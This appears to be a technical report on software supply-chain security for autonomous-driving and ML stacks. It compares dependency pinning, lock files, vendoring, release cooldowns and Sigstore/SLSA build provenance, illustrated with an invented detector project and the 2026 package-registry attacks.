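A record of what went into a model doesn't show how the model behaves. Friedman and Leiserson accept this, and point out that systems that use outside data and tools can change from moment to moment. Even the G7 performance indicators don't include the share of pedestrians that a detector misses. CycloneDX can record accuracy figures, but they remain unverified until someone repeats the test.

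The record can identify the weights, data and known limits to which a test result applies. Because Northlane wrote "untested in snow" in the description, a carmaker that sells in Norway knows to test in snow first.

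## How dependency pinning works

A bill of materials can list the versions that Northlane tested, but it can't stop the next build from fetching something else. Pinning can, though teams pin to very different degrees. A team that has "pinned its dependencies" may have fixed the versions of only the few packages it named itself.

### Degrees of pinning

| Degree | Example | What it fixes | What can still change |
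|---|---|---|---|
| Version range | `flask>=2.0` | The package's name and its oldest acceptable version | The version, and everything the package brings with it |
| Exact version | `flask==3.1.1` | The version of that one package | Its dependencies, and which file the installer gets |
| Exact versions for every package | The output of `pip freeze` | The version of each direct and transitive dependency | The files behind those versions |
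| Lock file with hashes | `uv.lock` | Every package file | Nothing, until someone updates the lock file |
| Vendored copy | A `vendor` folder in the project | The dependency's code, which the project now stores itself | Nothing, until someone commits a change |
| Build step fixed by commit | `actions/checkout@de0fac2e…` | The code of the step | What that code downloads when it runs |
| Container image fixed by digest (its hash) | `autoware@sha256:29a349ea…` | Every file in the image | The machine underneath, and anything the user attaches |

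Flask is a Python package for building websites. *Defense in Depth*, a guide on bernat.tech by a maintainer of several Python packaging tools, warns that if a team allows a range of Flask versions, a compromised version 3.1.1 could arrive in its next install even if nobody has changed any code.

Pinning `flask==3.1.1` protects against a poisoned 3.1.2, but it doesn't pin the six other packages installed with Flask, so their versions can still change within the allowed ranges. The version number also doesn't identify a single file, because one release can include separate files for different processors and operating systems. An attacker who takes over the maintainer's account can add a poisoned file for a platform that had none. PyPI never accepts a second file with the same name, and it stops accepting new files for a release after 14 days, which limits this attack to recent releases. A company's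 private registry may have neither rule.

`pip freeze` prints the exact version of every installed package. PyPI does not treat this list as a lock file because it has no hashes, though many developers do.

Libraries should not pin any dependencies in the packages they publish, according to bernat.tech. If one library required version 3.1.1 of some package and another required 3.1.2, nobody could install both. Libraries therefore publish version ranges, and the team that builds the final application has to lock the exact versions.

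### From a manifest to an installed package

Suppose Northlane's engineers train walkernet with two invented Python packages, trainkit for the training itself and rainpaint for adding rain to photographs. Their manifest lists:

```
dependencies = [
  "trainkit>=2.0",
  "rainpaint~=1.4.0",
]
```

The second line accepts any 1.4 release. An engineer runs `uv lock`, a command of the package manager uv, which works through the list as follows:

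1. It looks up the available versions in the registry and tries the newest ones that the manifest allows, trainkit 2.6.0 and rainpaint 1.4.2.
2. It reads what each of them needs. Both use an arithmetic library called gridnum. Trainkit needs version 3.0 or later, and rainpaint needs a version below 4.
3. The newest gridnum is 4.1.0, which rainpaint can't use, so uv takes 3.9.0. If no version suited both, uv would try older releases of trainkit and rainpaint, and would report an error if it ran out of them.
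4. It repeats the process for gridnum's own dependencies until nothing is missing.
5. It writes the result to `uv.lock`.

In simplified form, the entry for gridnum is:

```
name = "gridnum"
version = "3.9.0"
wheels = [
  { url = "…/gridnum-3.9.0-x86_64.whl",  hash = "sha256:c41f…" },
  { url = "…/gridnum-3.9.0-aarch64.whl", hash = "sha256:08ba…" },
]
```

A wheel is a Python package in ready-to-install form. The first wheel here is for ordinary desktop processors and the second is for ARM processors, such as the one in Nvidia's Jetson. Astral, which makes uv, designed the lock file to cover every platform at once, so the desktop and the vehicle can share it and get the same version, although the two wheels contain different machine code.

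The engineer commits `uv.lock` to the project's repository. When a colleague or a build server later installs from it, uv does not look for newer versions. It downloads the listed files, computes the SHA-256 hash of each, and compares. The check takes a few lines of Python:

```python
import hashlib

locked = "08ba…"   # from uv.lock

with open("gridnum-3.9.0-aarch64.whl", "rb") as file:
    found = hashlib.sha256(file.read()).hexdigest()

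if found != locked:
    raise SystemExit("gridnum 3.9.0: hash mismatch, not installed")
```

The check has to come before installation because some Python packages run their own code while they install. It detects files altered on the registry, on a mirror or in a cache. Like any pin, it can't detect a file that was already malicious when the engineer ran `uv lock`.

### Enforcing the lock

A lock file helps only if the installer obeys it. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* (2026), which compares lock files in more than a dozen package managers, warns that many of the ordinary install commands first update the lock file from the manifest and then install. Suppose a Northlane engineer adds a third package to the manifest and forgets to update the lock. The build server can then do one of three things, depending on the command:

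| Command | What happens |
|---|---|
| `uv sync` | uv picks a version of the new package on the spot, rewrites the lock file and installs |
| `uv sync --frozen` | uv installs exactly what the old lock file lists and leaves the new package out |
| `uv sync --locked` | uv stops with an error |

With the plain command, the server chooses a version that no engineer has seen. Semgrep recommends `--frozen`. The UK Office of the Public Guardian's *Python Dependencies with uv* requires `--locked` on build servers and in deployments. For a safety-related product, `--locked` is the better choice because it reveals the mistake immediately. JavaScript has a similar pair of commands: `npm install` can rewrite the lock file, while `npm ci` can't.

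If only some lines in a file have hashes, a package whose line lacks one can go unchecked with no message, according to bernat.tech. This is true of uv's pip-style install command, but pip stops with an error. If the whole file lacks hashes, neither tool checks anything unless the user adds `--require-hashes`.

The lock file is also useful after an attack. Semgrep gives the example of a team that needs to know whether it ever used version 4.17.2 of lodash, a JavaScript library, when its manifest accepts any version. The team can't tell from the manifest, but it can from the lock file's dated history, provided its machines installed from that file.

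### The March 2026 attack in numbers

According to PyPI, the malicious LiteLLM releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, or 152 of the 1,440 minutes in a day. An unlocked build that ran once at a random time that day and installed the newest version therefore had about a 10.6% chance of installing the malware.

More builds raise the risk quickly. The chance that one build misses the window is 89.4%, so the chance that ten independent builds all miss it is 0.894 multiplied by itself ten times, about 33%. That leaves a 67% chance that at least one of them installs the malware. For a window of *w* minutes and *n* builds a day, the formula is 1 − (1 − *w*/1,440)ⁿ. Applied to the other poisoned releases from 2026, it gives:

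| Malicious release | Minutes on PyPI | One unlocked build that day | Ten unlocked builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| telnyx, March | 222 | 15% | 81% |
| LiteLLM, March | 152 | 11% | 67% |
| LiteLLM, October | 104 | 7% | 53% |

LiteLLM's own estimate of 40 minutes for the March attack would make the figures 3% and 25%. How fast someone reports a malicious release therefore matters about as much as how often a team builds.

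Real builds aren't spread randomly over the day. The March releases went up at 10:39 UTC and came down at about 13:11, in the middle of the European working day. If a team ran ten builds at random times between 08:00 and 18:00 UTC, each build had a 25% chance of falling in that window, and the chance that at least one did was 95%. In California it was before dawn, so only automated builds were at risk. Ten builds spaced evenly over 24 hours, one every 144 minutes, would have been certain to include one in the 152-minute window.

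A build that enforces an existing lock file does not install new releases, so the risk arises when somebody updates the lock. A team that did so once a week, at a random time, had a 1.5% chance of picking up the March malware, however many builds it ran. If it did pick up the malware, every machine that installed from the new lock file before PyPI blocked the package would have received it.

PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version. The share of teams without a lock was probably lower, because build servers that start from nothing install packages far more often than careful teams that keep them in a local cache.

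### Copies, build steps and images

Vendoring means keeping a copy of a dependency in one's own repository. Cilium, a networking program for cloud servers, vendors all its dependencies written in the Go language. Its maintainers say in a post for CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, that their builds don't contact outside servers for these modules and that an automatic check compares the copies with the project's dependency lists.

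The main benefit of vendoring is that people can see what changes. Code review shows the altered lines when a vendored dependency is updated, but only a new version number and hash for an ordinary dependency. The maintainers mention a fake version of the Go package `urfave/cli`, published under the name `utfave`. In a vendored project, the misspelled name would appear in the review as a new folder. Somebody would still have to notice the one wrong letter, and few reviewers will read thousands of changed lines in a library they didn't write.

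Vendored copies also tend to drift from the originals. pip includes copies of its own dependencies, and its *Vendoring Policy* states that the developers cut one, setuptools, down to a single part and edited that part to use another bundled package. As with comma.ai's reduced FFmpeg, users can then no longer tell from the version number whether a published flaw affects the copy.

Build steps need pins too. Add-ons for GitHub's build service are called actions, and a project can select one by the 40-character hash of a commit instead of a tag. When TeamPCP moved the Trivy action's tags in March, projects pinned to an earlier commit kept the old code. Cilium's developers pin every action to a commit and write the readable version beside it as a comment. Astral does the same and also checks that each commit belongs to a real release. GitHub can find a commit under a project's name even if it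 exists only in somebody else's copy of that project, so a hash alone doesn't prove that the project's maintainers wrote the code.

Updating dozens of 40-character hashes by hand is impractical, so both teams use software that proposes each new hash as a change to review. Cilium's maintainers also considered keeping their own copy of every action, but decided against it because an outdated copy with an unpatched flaw would itself be a security problem.

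A digest is the equivalent of a commit hash for container images. Autoware tells users to fetch an image by a tag such as `core-jazzy`, which delivers whatever image has that tag at the time. A tag can include a date or version number, which makes an accidental change unlikely, but whoever controls the account can still move the tag to another image. GitHub's page for an older Autoware image listed the tag `latest-runtime-cuda` and a SHA-256 digest for each of two processor types. A team that fetches by digest gets the same image every time, or an error if the image is gone.

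### How the open driving stacks do it

Semgrep's comparison marks plain C and C++ "no" for every lock file feature. Most of the code in a driving stack is C++, so each project has had to devise its own way to pin dependencies.

Comma.ai replaced `apt-get`, Ubuntu's package installer, with a collection of libraries wrapped as Python packages. The repository, *dependencies* (2025), lists three reasons for the change. `apt-get` is slow, it updates packages on a schedule that comma.ai doesn't control, and its versions differ from those on a Mac. A developer can now get the same versions on Linux or a recent Mac by copying the openpilot repository and running `uv sync`.

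The company's page on the PyPI registry, *comma.ai*, lists 20 of these packages. Some are libraries that can run in the car. Others are development tools, such as a code checker, a test framework, and a compiler for small ARM chips like the one on the panda, the board that enforces openpilot's safety limits. Engineers often forget to pin the compiler, even though a different compiler can turn the same source code into a different program.

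Before comma.ai published these packages on PyPI, it had developers fetch them from branches of its GitHub repository, such as `release-ffmpeg`. A branch can change, but a lock file records the commit it pointed to. That commit contained only a small wrapper, and the compiled library was a separate file in a GitHub release. Unless the wrapper checks that file's hash, the lock file pins the wrapper but not the library. Publishing on PyPI fixes this because the package file contains the library, and the lock file records the package file's hash.

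The rest of openpilot's code relies on the version-control system Git. The steps in *openpilot development workflow* include updating the project's submodules, which are other repositories that Git pins to a specific commit, and fetching large files with Git LFS, an extension that leaves a SHA-256 hash in the repository in place of each file. Comma.ai also removes dependencies where it can. Its engineers commented that "the best dependencies are the ones you delete" when, for release 0.11, they dropped the test tool pytest, the build tool scons and four other packages from their car-interface library.

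Drivers install the software differently from developers. According to the project's front page, *openpilot*, they type the address `openpilot.comma.ai` into the device, which delivers the current release branch. The car therefore follows a branch name that comma.ai can point to new code. This lets comma.ai send repairs to cars, but it also makes a driver's protection depend on who can change that branch.

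Autoware spreads its code over many repositories. According to Autoware's *repositories/\*.repos files*, the main repository contains lists of the others, and a tool called vcs2l downloads everything on a list. The file `autoware.repos` lists the essential repositories, and `autoware-nightly.repos` switches some of them to the newest development code.

Each entry can name a commit, a tag or a branch, but only a commit is a firm pin. In November 2025, a developer's draft, *feat(proposal draft, submodule): manage repositories as submodules instead of vcstool* (paulsohn, 2025), converted the lists into Git submodules for 34 repositories. At least 20 of the entries named a tag or a commit. When the developer switched to the nightly settings, the code of eight repositories changed, including the two largest parts of the driving software, Autoware Core and Autoware Universe.

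Submodules would be stricter than the present lists because Git would record a commit for every repository, even where the list names a tag or a branch. The draft was meant to start a discussion, and Autoware's documentation still describes the `.repos` files. It also describes a list for community extensions, which the user's computer generates and Git doesn't track. Two engineers on the same Autoware release can therefore have different extensions, and the shared repository won't show the difference.

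A newcomer can end up with an unpinned copy of Autoware, because cloning the repository gives the main development branch. Users who want a stable version must also run `git checkout 2.0.0`. Even then, the ROS and Ubuntu packages come from servers whose contents change over time.

Apollo mixes several methods. Its operator web page has a lock file for JavaScript packages, which is probably why scanners could read so many of Apollo's dependencies. Its C++ code uses Bazel, a build tool from Google. A Bazel rule that downloads a library can include the SHA-256 hash of the archive, and the build stops if the archive doesn't match. If the rule has no hash, Bazel can't make this check, and it doesn't check libraries already installed in the container where developers build Apollo.

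### What gets past a pin

Suppose Northlane's build uses an action that runs a security scanner, and the engineers have pinned the action to a commit. The action's code can't change, but if it downloads the newest release of the scanner each time it runs, the build would still have fetched the poisoned Trivy 0.69.4 in March. Astral reports that neither GitHub nor other companies' tools detect such downloads well, so its engineers read the actions they use. When they find one, they ask the action's authors to store its hash in the action itself.

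An action can also call a second action by its tag. Northlane's pin covers only the first, so an attacker who moves the second action's tag can still reach the build. GitHub has a setting that blocks any action not pinned to a full commit hash, including actions that other actions call. Astral had to persuade the maintainers of the actions it uses to add the missing hashes before it could turn the setting on. GitHub has also announced a lock section for build files that would list every direct and transitive action.

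The graphics driver is a bigger gap for driving software. Meka, Gutha and colleagues (2026) ran Autoware Universe 0.45.1 on a real car from a container image and credit the image with removing differences in dependencies and setup. That holds for the files inside the image, but a container uses the host computer's kernel and graphics driver. According to an older version of Autoware's instructions, `apt` can install a new Nvidia driver, after which the container won't start until the user restarts the machine.

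A container that fails to start is easy to notice, but a new driver or runtime that works and rounds some results differently could push a pedestrian's score below the braking threshold without changing any hash. The same gap exists in training. TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, installs the packages for its Autoware-ML training software from a lock file, but the Nvidia driver must already be on the machine, and so must the CUDA toolkit if developers work outside the container. A carmaker can close the gap in the vehicle by building a single image of the whole operating system, including the driver, and recording that image's hash.

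Models are the easiest item to leave unpinned, because a program often fetches them with its own code and no package manager is involved. Suppose Northlane publishes walkernet on Hugging Face. A program can download it in two ways:

```python
from huggingface_hub import hf_hub_download

# whatever the main branch holds today
hf_hub_download("northlane/walkernet", "weights.onnx")

# the file as it was at one commit
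hf_hub_download("northlane/walkernet", "weights.onnx", revision="7d1c…")
```

In real code the last value is the full 40-character commit hash. If Northlane replaces the weights, a carmaker that uses the first call will get a different detector in its next build, even though its lock file, container digest and own code have not changed.

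## Whether pinning makes a system safer

A team that locks its dependencies avoids a poisoned release like LiteLLM 1.82.8, but it keeps every flaw in the locked versions until somebody updates them. The alternative is floating, where the team accepts a range of versions and each new installation fetches the newest release in that range.

Practitioners disagree about whether pinning or floating is safer. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites a survey in which 17 experts and 134 developers ranked pinning among the three best-value safeguards against supply-chain attacks, and a 2020 survey in which most developers who used npm preferred floating.

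### The two arguments

The case for pinning rests on three claims:

- Attackers publish malicious releases of genuine packages.
- A pinned project does not install a new release until somebody on the team chooses it.
- By then, somebody else will have found the malicious code.

So does the case for floating:

- Old versions contain known flaws that newer versions fix.
- Attackers exploit known flaws.
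- Teams that pin are slow to update.

The 2026 attacks show that attackers publish malicious releases, and the attacks have continued. In September, Willison (2026) passed on a warning from the team behind Rust's package registry that attackers were inviting maintainers of popular packages to video calls and tricking them into installing malware. The other claims hold only under certain conditions.

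### A simulated year of npm

He and colleagues tested whether pinning the packages a project names itself keeps new releases out. They sampled 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects on GitHub and took each project's manifest as it stood in September 2022. They then used an undocumented npm option, which installs dependencies as if on a past date, to see what each project would have received at five points over the next 12 months.

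The simulation ran twice for each project, once with the developers' original manifest and once with every version range replaced by its lowest version. For example, `^8.3.5`, which accepts any release from 8.3.5 up to but not including 9.0.0, became `8.3.5`. The manifests stayed unchanged during the simulated year.

| Average per project | Manifest as written | All direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
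| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in several versions at once | 22.38 | 23.51 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Floating links in the whole dependency graph | 432.35 | 427.83 |

The pinned projects had 27% more vulnerable dependencies and 47% more outdated ones, but only 1% fewer floating links, through which a new release could arrive without anyone choosing it. The median GitHub project in the sample depended directly on 11 packages in production and indirectly on about 150 more. Pinning the 11 doesn't change the version ranges that other developers set for the 150.

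The effect of pinning depends strongly on the size of the dependency graph. He et al. fitted a statistical model in which pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating links by −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of packages in the graph. The model predicts about 17% fewer floating links for a project with 50 packages and about 13% more for one with 2,000. The effect changes sign at about 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

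### How a pin can add floating links

The reversal comes from the way npm handles conflicts. If two packages need the same third package, npm looks for one version that suits both. If there is none, it installs two versions side by side.

Suppose Northlane builds a web page for reviewing walkernet's mistakes. The page uses two invented packages, plotbox for charts and labelkit for captions. Plotbox itself depends on labelkit 1.2 or later, and labelkit depends on three small packages for formatting dates, units and text.

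```
Manifest with ranges: 6 floating links
  page           floats to  plotbox 2.4.0
  page           floats to  labelkit 1.6.0
  plotbox 2.4.0  floats to  labelkit 1.6.0
  labelkit 1.6.0 floats to  datefmt, unitfmt, textfmt

Manifest with pins: 7 floating links
  page           pinned to  plotbox 2.0.0
  page           pinned to  labelkit 1.0.0
  plotbox 2.0.0  floats to  labelkit 1.6.0
  labelkit 1.0.0 floats to  datefmt, unitfmt, textfmt
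  labelkit 1.6.0 floats to  datefmt, unitfmt, textfmt
```

The pin on labelkit 1.0.0 conflicts with plotbox's requirement, so npm installs a second copy of labelkit with its own floating links. If labelkit needs *k* packages, the page has *k* + 3 floating links with ranges and 2*k* + 1 with pins, so pinning adds floating links whenever *k* is more than 2.

The example also shows a weakness in the measure. Replacing ranges with pins increases the number of floating links, but it reduces the packages an attacker could poison to reach the page from five to four, because plotbox is no longer a way in. As He and colleagues point out, an old copy may also need packages that newer versions have dropped. If labelkit 1.0.0 needed two such packages, the pinned page would have six ways in and would be worse off by either count.

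### Pinning in a hundred key packages

He and colleagues also simulated pinning by the maintainers of packages that much of npm relies on. They assumed that an attacker compromises a randomly chosen package among the 1,000 most influential, that a few maintainers pin their dependencies and review every update, and that everyone else uses floating versions. If no one pinned, an average attack would affect 1.93% of all npm downloads.

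If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pin their direct dependencies, the risk falls by 30.09%, to about 1.35% of downloads. If they could also pass on their complete set of pinned versions to everyone who installs their packages, the risk would fall by 75.81%, to about 0.47%. npm does not currently allow this, because it ignores a library's lock file when another project installs the library.

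These are best-case figures because the simulated maintainers recognise every malicious update and approve every good one without delay. Real reviewers would miss some attacks, and fixes would not reach users until they were approved. The 100 maintainers would also become more attractive targets.

### What the npm study does not show

The title of *Pinning Is Futile*, by He and colleagues, is broader than its evidence. The paper examines direct pins, and it recommends that application developers commit a lock file, as about 44% of the GitHub projects in its sample had done. A lock file keeps all of an application's dependency versions fixed until somebody regenerates it.

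This matters for Apollo because it has about 1,500 scanned dependencies, far above the crossover. Its operator web page has a lock file, so the reversal would affect the page only when a developer rebuilds that file.

The reversal also depends on npm's ability to install several versions of one package. Python's installers must find a single version that satisfies every package requiring it, so an incompatible pin usually causes an error instead of a second copy. In such ecosystems, He and colleagues expect direct pins to bring little benefit but not to increase the attack surface, though they did not test this.

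The simulation's estimates of pinning's drawbacks assume a team that pins its dependencies and then leaves the pins unchanged for a year. The simulation also pinned each package to the oldest version its manifest allowed, whereas a team that starts pinning today would normally choose the current one. Both assumptions make the pinned projects look more outdated than well-maintained ones would be.

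The extra vulnerabilities, 0.57 more vulnerable dependencies per project, are also less alarming than they look. Zhou and colleagues judged 92.0% of the scanner alerts they studied to be false. If that share applied here, which is uncertain because they studied a different set of projects, pinning would add about one real exposure for every 22 projects.

### How quickly people find malicious releases

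A lock file protects a project between updates, but each update is another chance to pick up a malicious release. A cooldown reduces that risk by excluding releases younger than a set age. If trainkit 2.6.0 came out yesterday and Northlane has a seven-day cooldown, the package manager locks the newest version that is at least a week old.

Whether a cooldown works depends on how soon somebody finds the malicious code. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes an influential analysis in which the developer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. In eight of them, the attackers had less than a week before somebody caught them. Woodruff estimated that a cooldown of one or two weeks would cut exposure by 80–90%.

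The attacks of 2026 fit this pattern. PyPI blocked the two malicious LiteLLM releases in March and the one in October within three hours, and the malicious telnyx releases within four. It quarantined telnyx automatically, because reports from a group of trusted researchers can trigger a block without waiting for PyPI staff. Attackers also hijacked axios, a very popular npm package, on 31 March. According to Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns*, a one-day delay in installing new releases would have been enough to stop that attack.

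But a list of prominent attacks includes only attacks that were found. The XZ backdoor, one of Woodruff's ten, was in official releases of a widely used compression tool for about five weeks in early 2024, so a seven-day cooldown would not have stopped it. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI much longer, from March 2021 to November 2024.

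That package had 37,100 downloads in total, or about 840 a month, while LiteLLM has about 1,700 a minute. Popular packages have many users who may notice a problem and many security companies scanning them. A cooldown therefore protects well against attacks on packages like LiteLLM and axios, but much less well against attacks on an obscure library that reads data from one model of lidar sensor.

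Attackers can also adapt by writing malware that does nothing for two weeks. Scanners that read the code might still find it, but users would have no crashes or strange network traffic to report.

### Support in current tools

Cooldowns spread quickly once attacks on package registries became common. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, tracks the support in each tool:

| Tool | Purpose | Cooldown |
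|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript packages | Since February 2026 |
| uv | Python packages | Since December 2025, with exceptions for individual packages |
| pip | Python packages | Since January 2026 with a fixed date, since April 2026 with a number of days |
| Cargo | Rust packages | Experimental since August 2026 |
| Go, Composer | Go and PHP packages | Under discussion |
| Dependabot | GitHub's bot that proposes updates | Since July 2025; three days by default since July 2026 |

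Dependabot's default probably matters more than the rest of the table, because few projects had set a cooldown themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had set a cooldown, most often of seven days. None of the 135 had abandoned it entirely. In 43 of the 75 cases where security was the only motive, the developers were responding to a warning from an automatic checker.

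Dependabot's cooldown setting covers only the updates it proposes. A developer who runs an install command gets the newest release unless the package manager has its own cooldown.

Cooldown coverage has larger gaps for driving software. Nesbitt lists no cooldown for C++ package managers or for downloads of model weights. Ubuntu's packages have less need of a cooldown because a distribution maintainer reviews a new version before it reaches users. Most of Autoware comes from Git, where a tool may have no record of when a release appeared. Dependabot measures the age of a GitHub build step by the date of the commit behind its tag, so a release from yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown if its commit is 100 days old. Whoever makes a commit can also give it any date.

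### Who tries the new releases first

Paterson (2026) objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns work because other people install the bad release first and suffer for it. Brockmeier reports a related worry among readers of Woodruff's analysis, that attacks would go unnoticed for longer if everyone adopted a cooldown. Woodruff replies to both that security companies do much of the detection and have a financial reason to find malware as fast as possible.

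The two LiteLLM attacks support opposite sides of the debate over whether waiting to install new releases would still work if everyone did it. In March, a user discovered the malware because it crashed his computer, while in October a researcher at a security company was the first to report it. Researchers can download new releases whether or not anyone else installs them, so they would still catch attacks like October's if everyone waited. They might have caught March's later, and a cooldown of a few days allows time for that.

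Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds every new release for a few days before the public can install it. Meanwhile, scanners and volunteers could inspect the release, and the registry could notify the maintainers about it. That notice would have given LiteLLM's maintainers days instead of minutes to spot a release that none of them had approved. Debian similarly delays new packages by 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition.

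A queue would delay urgent fixes. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article points out that if maintainers can skip the queue, a malicious maintainer can too. An attacker with stolen credentials could also skip it. Paterson suggests that the registry's staff could review urgent releases faster and charge commercial publishers a fee for this. As of April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue.

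### How fast attackers use known flaws

Cooldowns also delay repairs. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, criticises them for adding days to the time a project already spends on old versions.

A cooldown is short, though, compared with the usual delay in adopting fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt releases that fixed known flaws. The median was 73.2 days for projects that used Dependabot's security updates, which the bot proposes only after somebody has published the flaw, and 10.4 days for those that had it propose every new version. More diligent teams may be more likely to choose the second setting, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. A team at 10.4 days that added a seven-day cooldown would still adopt fixes about eight weeks sooner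 than the median project using security updates.

Teams that pin can therefore be slow to update, but a cooldown accounts for little of the delay. What the added days cost depends on how soon attackers strike. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of the year:

| First known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
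|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE record appeared | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 31.5% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 29.9% |

VulnCheck's median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The security company Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned negative, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports. A negative average means that attackers typically strike before a fix exists, when neither floating nor pinning helps. VulnCheck's median is longer partly because its list includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit.

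VulnCheck's figures give a rough estimate of the risk from a week's delay. If the 75 flaws in the second row were spread evenly over the month, 17 would fall in the first week. Adding the 116 that attackers were already using gives 133, or 27% of the exploited flaws. If all 75 fell in the first week, the share would be 39%. Only about 14 in 1,000 published flaws are exploited, so a week's delay matters for four or five in every 1,000. The figures end in June 2026 and the median was falling, so the number may be higher now.

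Because of those few flaws, tools allow exceptions to the cooldown. Dependabot and Renovate, another update bot, skip it by default when an update fixes a published vulnerability. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts it when the locked version has a security advisory. With pip or uv, a developer can set the delay to zero for one command. An attacker could try to abuse an exception by attaching a false security notice to a malicious release, but the notice would also draw attention to the release.

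The exception works only if the team hears about the flaw. Tenable's *cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* reports that flaws take an average of 15 days to reach the US National Vulnerability Database. A team whose scanner relies on that database can wait longer for the alert than it would for a seven-day cooldown to end.

### When to float, lock or wait

Letting dependency versions float is the better policy when nobody will update the software by hand and a compromised machine would do little harm. One example is a volunteer's club website that stores no passwords, because it is always exposed to the internet and its most likely problem is an old flaw. Floating is also right for published libraries, whose users lock the versions themselves.

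Pinning only direct dependencies makes sense in a small project to avoid updates that break its code. It does little to protect against malicious releases, and in a large npm project without a lock file it may increase the risk from them.

Locking every dependency and never updating is right for work that has to stay unchanged. If Northlane wants to repeat the training run that produced walkernet 3, it needs the same packages, including their flaws. It should run them on a machine without internet access or valuable credentials, so that attackers can do little with those flaws.

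The best policy for the build servers and training machines behind a driving system is a full lock, regular updates with a cooldown, and an exception for urgent fixes. These machines hold credentials, so one malicious package can do great damage, and they run new code as soon as they install it. If Northlane updates its lock file every two weeks with a seven-day cooldown, it adopts a new release 7 to 21 days after publication, or 14 on average.

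Testing adds a longer delay for the software in the car. If testing takes six weeks, the public has at least that long to find malicious code in a component before it reaches the road. The cooldown is still necessary because the build server runs the component on the first day.

A slow test cycle becomes dangerous when attackers start exploiting a flaw in a component that handles data from outside the car, such as the software for its mobile connection. Northlane then needs to ship a repair in days. With a lock file, its engineers can change that one component, leave the rest as tested, and focus new tests on what the change affects. An unpinned build would also bring in every other release published since the last test, and the engineers would have to test those by the same deadline.

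## Proving where a component came from and that it is unchanged

Northlane's lock file keeps trainkit 2.6.0 the same on every machine, but the engineers need other evidence to show who made the package and how.

### Integrity, authenticity and provenance

| Property | Meaning | Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the file since a given moment | Compare its hash with a recorded one | The file was already bad at that moment |
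| Authenticity | A known person or organisation signed the file | Verify the signature | A thief used the signing key, or the signer is dishonest |
| Provenance | A known process built the file from known source code | Verify a signed record of the build | The source code is harmful |

A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature from a file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that file.

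A signature alone proves little about where a component came from. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires a signature on every file, according to *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of the evidence that registries publish about releases. But a developer can sign malware compiled on a laptop as easily as a clean release.

Even a file with all three properties can be dangerous. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains that a valid signature proves only that the signer had access to a certain identity during the build. Users still have to decide whether to trust that identity. The integer error in Autoware would have passed every check in the table because the project's own developers wrote the faulty code.

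### Making and checking a build record

Maintainers who sign files in the traditional way have to guard a private key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, replaces that key with one that exists for a few minutes. The in-toto project supplies a standard format for the signed record, known as an attestation. If trainkit's developers release their package through GitHub's build service, the process is:

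1. A release workflow, which is a script in trainkit's repository, builds the package on a fresh GitHub machine.
2. The workflow computes the file's hash and puts it in an in-toto statement about the build.
3. GitHub gives the workflow an identity token, a short-lived signed message that contains the repository, the workflow file and the commit.
4. The workflow generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the key to the workflow's identity.
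5. The workflow signs the statement and discards the private key.
6. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature.

In simplified form, trainkit's statement might be:

```
subject:   trainkit-2.6.0-py3-none-any.whl, sha256 6e17…
type:      SLSA provenance
builder:   GitHub Actions, GitHub's own machine
source:    trainkit/trainkit, commit 93ab…
workflow:  release.yml
inputs:    each build tool, with its hash
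```

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the build's instructions, parameters and environment variables as further contents of such a record.

Northlane's build server can then check the package:

1. It hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the statement.
2. It verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate.
3. It confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate and that Sigstore's public logs contain both the certificate and the signature.
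4. It compares the repository and workflow with the ones that Northlane expects.

A program can do the first three steps for any package without preparation. For the fourth, someone at Northlane must already have recorded that trainkit comes from `trainkit/trainkit`. An attacker who builds malware in a repository called `trainkit-ml/trainkit` gets a valid record, and only comparing the repository name with the expected one exposes the attack.

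Sigstore's users also have to trust Fulcio, which could issue a false certificate. The public logs reduce that risk only if developers search them for certificates they never requested.

### The SLSA levels

A build record is weak evidence if the person who ran the build could have forged it. SLSA grades how hard forgery would be. Version 1.2, from November 2025, has separate tracks for builds and source code.

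| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of the build exists |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record |
| Build 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys away from the build's own steps |
| Source 1 | The code is in a version-control system |
| Source 2 | The system preserves the history of changes and records how each revision came about |
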